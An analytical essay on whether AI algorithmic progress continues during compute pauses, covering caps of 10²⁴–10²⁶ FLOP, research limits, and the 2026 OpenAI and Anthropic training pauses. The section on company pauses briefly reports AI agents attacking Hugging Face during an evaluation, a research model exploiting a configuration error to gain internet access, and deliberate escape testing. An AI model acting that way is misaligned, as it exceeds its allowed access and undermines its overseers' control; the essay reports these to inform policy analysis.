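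All this concerns methods for models of the permitted size. If developers want to use a method in a run a hundred times larger after the pause, the relevant training compute is that of the future run, and no single experiment may exceed the cap. Whether more labour can make up for the missing large experiments then depends on how much researchers can learn from experiments that are too small (x), which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed.

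More research labour could indirectly make up for missing large experiments if it improved forecasts from small ones. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, but they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, largely because it is uncertain how far small experiments can predict the results of large ones. They also report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. A laboratory that could rule out most bad ideas in advance would need fewer experiments of any size.

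### How much research AI systems already do

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the roughly six months to August 2026. Tadepalli explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which kinds of research they include.

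OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the systems useful. It also shows that running AI researchers during a pause would take up chips that could be running experiments instead.

None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but few people would say they did eight times as much research. When Anthropic asked its staff, they estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

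Higher productivity also raises research effort less than proportionally when compute stays fixed. With equal weights in the formula above, four times the labour gives 2.25 times the research effort if σ is 2, and 1.6 times if σ is 0.5. METR's range gives about 1.2 to 1.5 times. Laboratories already have this help, and any speed-up it brings happens with or without a pause, so developers couldn't draw on it as extra help when large runs stop.

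AI systems perform unevenly on tests of research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours at optimisation problems, such as making a program faster. Reports from the models' developers show low success rates on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

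METR's test comes closest to measuring what extra AI labour would do in a pause, because almost any cap would allow the research it involves. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2. When human contributors to the project do this work, each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, and their returns fell much faster than those of human labour.

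The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where progress levelled off means little. Still, Cunningham and colleagues say that others have often noticed the same levelling off informally, and compare it to picking apples, where the agents quickly take every apple within reach and adding more agents of the same height doesn't help.

### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems would keep speeding up their own development even if human labour and training compute stopped growing. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their data, capability rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that raising efficiency by the same factor has the same effect. They also assume that methods improve in proportion to research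 effort, since both have been growing about threefold a year.

On these assumptions, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5). To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if Anthropic's staff are right about a fourfold gain, that works out to only 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). By this estimate, AI help is well short of the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising and may cross the threshold in the near future.

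Progress can continue below the threshold. Suppose φ is 0 and λ is 1, which fits their assumption about research effort, and human labour and compute are fixed. Without AI help, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. With AI help at 9% per point, each doubling takes about 36% longer than the one before. At the threshold, every doubling takes the same time. So even AI help too weak to cause an explosion could make a large difference in a long pause. Laboratories could also keep adding staff and chips under a cap on run size, whereas this example holds both fixed.

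The weakest assumption for a pause is that better methods are as good as more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence that much past progress helped mainly in large runs, and illustrate the problem with two simple formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 10 and methods improve from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 1,000 under the first formula. Under the second, it stays at 100 because better methods have no effect until runs grow. In that extreme case, a laboratory could employ any number of researchers during a pause without improving its models at all.

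But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long-lasting limit on compute, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Labour would then be valuable again, but for a different kind of research. Nobody knows how much this research would find, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to try it.

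AI labour may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on work that is quick to check, such as speeding up code, and less with new network designs, which take longer to test. They therefore think temporary spurts of progress are likely.

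### Full automation and today's systems

Many arguments about AI research assume systems that can fully replace human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that would equal 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. They calculate that after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

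That calculation deliberately leaves out limits on compute and data. It also relies on past estimates of how much methods improve when research labour grows. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the returns would be lower if compute were fixed or grew slowly. They say productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

Tadepalli's model is closer to the situation in a pause, because humans still do some of the research. It treats research as a large number of tasks that are complements. If AI can do a share α of them and there are L human researchers, total research effort can never exceed

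L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

however many copies of the AI a laboratory runs. Here σ is the elasticity between tasks, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If α were 26%, the same as Anthropic's figure for work done with little supervision, the ceiling would be about 2.2 times what the human researchers could do alone. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), it would be 1.35 times. Anthropic's figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as α, but the example shows why a vast number of today's systems wouldn't amount to AutomatedCorp.

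The ceiling rises steeply as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. When AI can do 80% of them, the ceiling is 5 times the human level if σ is 0, and about 60 times if σ is 0.61. AI systems would also continue to improve under a cap. The length of the software and research tasks they can complete has recently been growing about sevenfold a year, and Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46% of this growth, on a log scale, comes from better methods. If methods kept improving at the same pace, task length would still grow about 2.4-fold a year without any growth in training compute.

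Tadepalli ran simulations with human labour and physical compute held fixed, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't a probability, since the result depends heavily on uncertain estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. Because the model leaves out experiment compute, it can't show whether abundant AI labour could make up for missing large experiments, though it can help show whether such labour might become abundant during a pause.

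For a pause of a year or two that began now, the evidence on today's AI systems is therefore a better guide than AutomatedCorp. These systems would speed up coding and small experiments, but people would still do much of the debugging and choose many of the research directions. If a pause lasted long enough for permitted models to take over most research, labour would no longer be scarce, and the number and size of experiments would matter much more.

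## What different pause rules would allow, with a worked two-year estimate

The pause rule would determine how large an experiment researchers could run. The table compares three rules, assuming that today's largest training run used 10²⁶ FLOP. If that run used closer to 10²⁷ FLOP, the low cap would allow experiments only 0.1% as large.

| Rule | Largest permitted run | Share of today's largest run | Research on better methods |
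|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at today's largest run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100% | Unrestricted |
| Low cap | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1% | Unrestricted |
| Low cap with research limits | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1% | Mostly banned for general-purpose AI |

A cap at today's largest run leaves developers the most room, since it blocks only tests above the cap.

### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

The low cap comes from a proposal by MIRI's governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Post-training would have its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. The team expects the halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which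 could take decades.

Even without the agreement's restrictions on research, its cap would prohibit new training runs the size of those behind DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴), neither of which is among the largest models. But the cap alone would have blocked none of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, since each took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to discover. About a dozen took more than 10²² FLOP and might have needed approval.

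So researchers could still find new methods, but they would have trouble showing that the methods work in big models. If a test needs at least 1/100 of the final run's compute, a 10²⁴ FLOP experiment can validate a method for runs of at most 10²⁶ FLOP, which developers can already do.

New models would also start far behind the old ones. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need methods 100 times as efficient to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take a little over four years if efficiency improves threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and nearly eighteen at 1.3-fold. Distillation could shorten the wait, because developers could still train new models on the outputs of the stronger old ones.

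Until new models caught up, the best models would be those that existed when the agreement began, and developers could improve them only with tools, scaffolding and limited post-training. The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training is roughly the compute DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. That is enough for many of the less compute-intensive techniques, but far less than a leading laboratory would want to use on a frontier model.

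### Adding limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but think a cap on compute won't work for long if methods keep improving.

Their main worry is that the compute needed for a given capability will keep falling, by their estimate by a factor of 3 a year. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After ten years of threefold annual improvement, a single H100 could train an equally capable model in about half a day.

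They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. Other estimates put the factor between 20 and 77 at the run sizes of its time, or more like three or four years of progress. A jump like that might come with little warning, whereas regulators could see a steady trend coming and adjust the thresholds.

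Finally, somebody might develop an alternative to deep learning that needs far less compute. A cap on FLOP would do little to stop this.

Governments would enforce the research limits through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list. A novel method in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

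Forethought replies that the threefold rate is probably too high if training run sizes are fixed, because so much past progress depended on scale. A lower rate would reduce the need to ban and monitor research.

This is a good reply to the worry about a steady fall in the compute needed for training, at least for a pause of a few years, but it is less convincing for one that lasts decades. Even if the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, after ten years 16 unmonitored H100s could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today in about four months. The reply also doesn't address sudden jumps, since most of the Transformer's gain was available without larger runs. The argument from scale dependence concerns methods within deep learning, so it doesn't apply to a different kind of AI that needs little compute.

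The agreement would also ban research that makes violations harder to detect. Whether that ban is a good idea doesn't depend on how much methods rely on scale.

### Letting runs grow while slowing research

The AI Futures Project has proposed nearly the reverse of a cap. Its AI 2040 plan, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by having governments slow research into better methods while training runs kept growing, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035.

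Forethought objects that larger runs make the best improvements much easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times as efficient. Almost anyone who tried it would notice the gain. Larger runs would also benefit from new methods that don't help at today's sizes.

The objection is strongest for improvements that somebody is likely to try by accident. But bigger runs don't reveal every improvement. Developers learned they were training on too little data only when DeepMind compared many combinations of model size and amount of data. A rule that allowed large runs but restricted such comparisons might keep some improvements hidden. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden comparisons from routine testing, though.

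### Limiting prediction error instead of FLOP

Under a FLOP cap, a better method can still produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, the prediction error a model reaches in main training. A company would commit not to go below each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

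A limit on loss counts progress from better methods as well as from more compute. A developer that found a way to reach the limit with a third of the compute would just reach it sooner. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so progress in post-training could continue under such a rule. Better data is also a problem, because a model trained on different text can have a higher loss and still be more useful.

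### Where the research effort would go

A pause would speed up efficiency research. If laboratories can't do larger runs, the obvious way for them to stay ahead is to get more out of the runs they are allowed.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a pause is unlikely to speed up work on methods. For that to happen, staff or money would have to move from scaling to methods, or laboratories must have been making less progress on methods than they could have. The post argues that each of these is implausible, because people who are good at scaling up training may not be good at inventing methods, laboratories aren't short of money for research, and it is hard to see why they would have neglected easy improvements.

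But the list leaves out chips, which laboratories must divide between research and large training runs. Judging by past budgets, stopping every final run would free enough chips to raise other research compute by about 11 to 29%. So laboratories would likely redirect some compute to other research, but probably not a dramatic amount.

Effort could also move away from methods. Researchers may lose interest in an idea that mainly helps above the cap, since they can't show that it works and their employer can't use it. AI Impacts suggests that a laboratory might turn to products, then go back to methods once it has used up the easy product improvements. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists plenty of other work that a frontier pause would still allow, including fine-tuning, better scaffolding, new ways to organise companies around AI and more efficient use of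 data centres.

Stronger models also bring in revenue, researchers and investment in chips, so a pause could reduce all three. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also leads to better methods. In their model, the length of task that AI systems can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows progress from methods. But a cap on the size of training runs needn't slow the growth of total compute. If laboratories kept buying chips at the old rate and used them for smaller experiments, it isn't clear that the result would apply.

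### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately, and some of it resumed fairly quickly.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how much they slowed the search for better methods.

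A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI spent the time looking for weaknesses in its own systems, partly by having AI agents try to escape from them. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

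Anthropic's delay is closer to a frontier training pause because it applies to main training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that small-scale research and development continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote, summarised in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), that this research would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. The delay was still in force in early December, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

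The staff changes are some of the only evidence of how a pause redirects effort. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs to its new secure systems. Neither company put everyone on efficiency research. But both had paused to improve safety, so a laboratory that stopped only because the law required it might behave quite differently.

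Outsiders also can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's pauses that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so the delay hadn't stopped it from improving its products.

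Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research and development would continue. He thinks this is slightly too low. By comparison, his group's model predicts that full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later if a company waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model for that research. These estimates come from a forecasting model that gives AI-driven research a central role, so they aren't evidence for that view.

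None of the pauses lasted long enough for anyone to measure progress in methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the gain is about 14% over six weeks and 3% over 11 days. If it improves 1.3-fold a year, the six-week gain is about 3%. Outsiders can't detect differences of that size, especially when companies don't publish their training compute. OpenAI's summer pause also covered reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's covered main training, and neither company capped run size.

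### Two years under a cap

With no long pause to learn from, the best anyone can do is take rates of improvement from ordinary years and work out what they would imply. If better methods improve efficiency by a factor of g each year, two years bring a gain of

G = g²

The table uses four rates from earlier sections. It also shows the gain if only half of it, on a log scale, carries over to a larger run. Halving a gain on a log scale means taking its square root, so a ninefold gain becomes threefold.

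| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Gain after two years | If half survives | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Runs fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, over 11 years | 1.7× | 1.3× | 42× |
| 2.1× | Same study, with runs growing | 4.4× | 2.1× | 110× |
| 3× | Statistical models of past progress | 9× | 3× | 225× |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 100× | 10× | 2,500× |

The last column gives the growth in effective compute if the largest runs also grow fivefold a year, which multiplies the two-year gain by 25. This assumed rate is a little faster than the roughly fourfold annual growth between 2014 and 2023.

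If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that trains a model of today's size after a two-year pause gets the same result as using nine times as much compute with today's methods. Without a pause, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, so a ninefold gain is worth about ten months of ordinary progress. On the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each e-fold increase in compute adds 0.168, so a ninefold gain adds 0.37, about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

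The last column may understate the effect of a pause, because it uses the same rate of improvement in methods with or without one. If many improvements depend on increasingly large training runs, methods might improve 2.1-fold a year without a pause and 1.3-fold a year with one. Total growth over two years would then be 110-fold without a pause and 1.7-fold with one.

**Cap at today's largest run.** A rate between 2.1 and 3 a year seems reasonable, which gives a gain of 4.4 to 9 after two years. The 2.1 figure is a reasonable low end, even though it comes from a period when runs were growing, because it leaves out post-training and most work on data, and both would continue. A developer could also test every combination of methods at full size, so there is no reason to discount the gain for a model within the cap. A rate of 10 would be possible only if very little of the recent progress depended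 on larger runs.

**Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.** The range should be wider, perhaps 1.3 to 3. Researchers have worked with runs of this size for longer and have probably found more of what works, but they would also have much stronger models to learn from. Even a ninefold gain would still leave new models about 11 times short of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with today's methods. The discount for failed validation would apply as soon as developers returned to runs of today's size.

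**Low cap with research limits.** If everyone complied and used only approved methods, the rate would be 1, meaning no gain. Some research would probably continue in secret or be labeled as a permitted application, so the rate could be as high as 1.3. These researchers couldn't openly use their discoveries in a monitored run, but they could keep them until the agreement ended.

The rate for each rule and the discount of half are guesses. The published estimates cover years without a pause, and even the rate of 1.3 comes from extrapolating small experiments and includes the discovery of the Transformer. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, but progress might be fast in the first months, while researchers work through their existing ideas, and then slow down. A single discovery on the scale of the Transformer would make any of these figures far too low.

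### After the pause

The effective compute of the first larger run after the pause depends on chips as well as methods. If laboratories kept buying chips at the old rate and could immediately do a run 25 times as large as today's, a ninefold gain from methods would bring effective compute to 225 times today's, the same as without a pause. If only a threefold gain survived (half of ninefold on a log scale), effective compute would be 75 times today's, and the developer would be about five months behind its no-pause schedule.

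This is close to what AI Impacts calls a catch-up model, in which laboratories return to the path they would have followed without the pause. In the opposite model, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays it by two years. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two, partly because developers learn from each large run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. A developer that went straight to a run 25 times larger than its last would lack that experience.

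### Why a backlog may not combine cleanly

Suppose the ninefold gain consists of 20 changes that each improve efficiency by about 12%. Researchers have tested them together at the cap, and they work. The developer then uses all 20 in a much larger run. If the resulting model is worse than the scaling law predicted, any of the changes could be responsible.

The developer could find out by repeating the run with a tenth of the compute, leaving out a different change each time. Twenty of these tests would take twice as much compute as the large run. Removing changes in groups would take less, but it can miss a problem that appears only when two particular changes occur together, and 20 changes make 190 pairs.

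If failed changes do nothing in the larger run, 10 of the 20 have to fail to lose half of the gain. If each failed change does as much harm as a successful one does good, only 5 have to fail, because the harm from those 5 cancels the benefit of another 5.

Nobody has measured how much of a backlog's gain would carry over to larger runs. The closest evidence is on how well changes combine at a single size. Combined changes produced less than a quarter of the expected gain, on a log scale, in the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues, and almost all of it in the smaller GPT that Sanderson and colleagues tested. A developer under a cap would already know how much the gains overlap at the permitted size, so only losses that first appear in larger runs would surprise it.

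Without a pause, developers add some new methods to each generation of models and learn which ones work before they add more. After a long pause, they would have several generations' worth of new methods to try at once. A cautious developer would probably start with the changes it trusts most, such as those that do the same calculation more efficiently, and add the rest over several runs. Part of the gain from the pause would then arrive months after it ended.

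How the pause ends also matters. AI Impacts suggests that a cap that rises gradually may be better than one that disappears on a fixed date. If the cap rose tenfold at a time, developers could test the backlog at each step. More of the backlog would eventually work in the largest runs, but capabilities would rise in stages instead of all at once.
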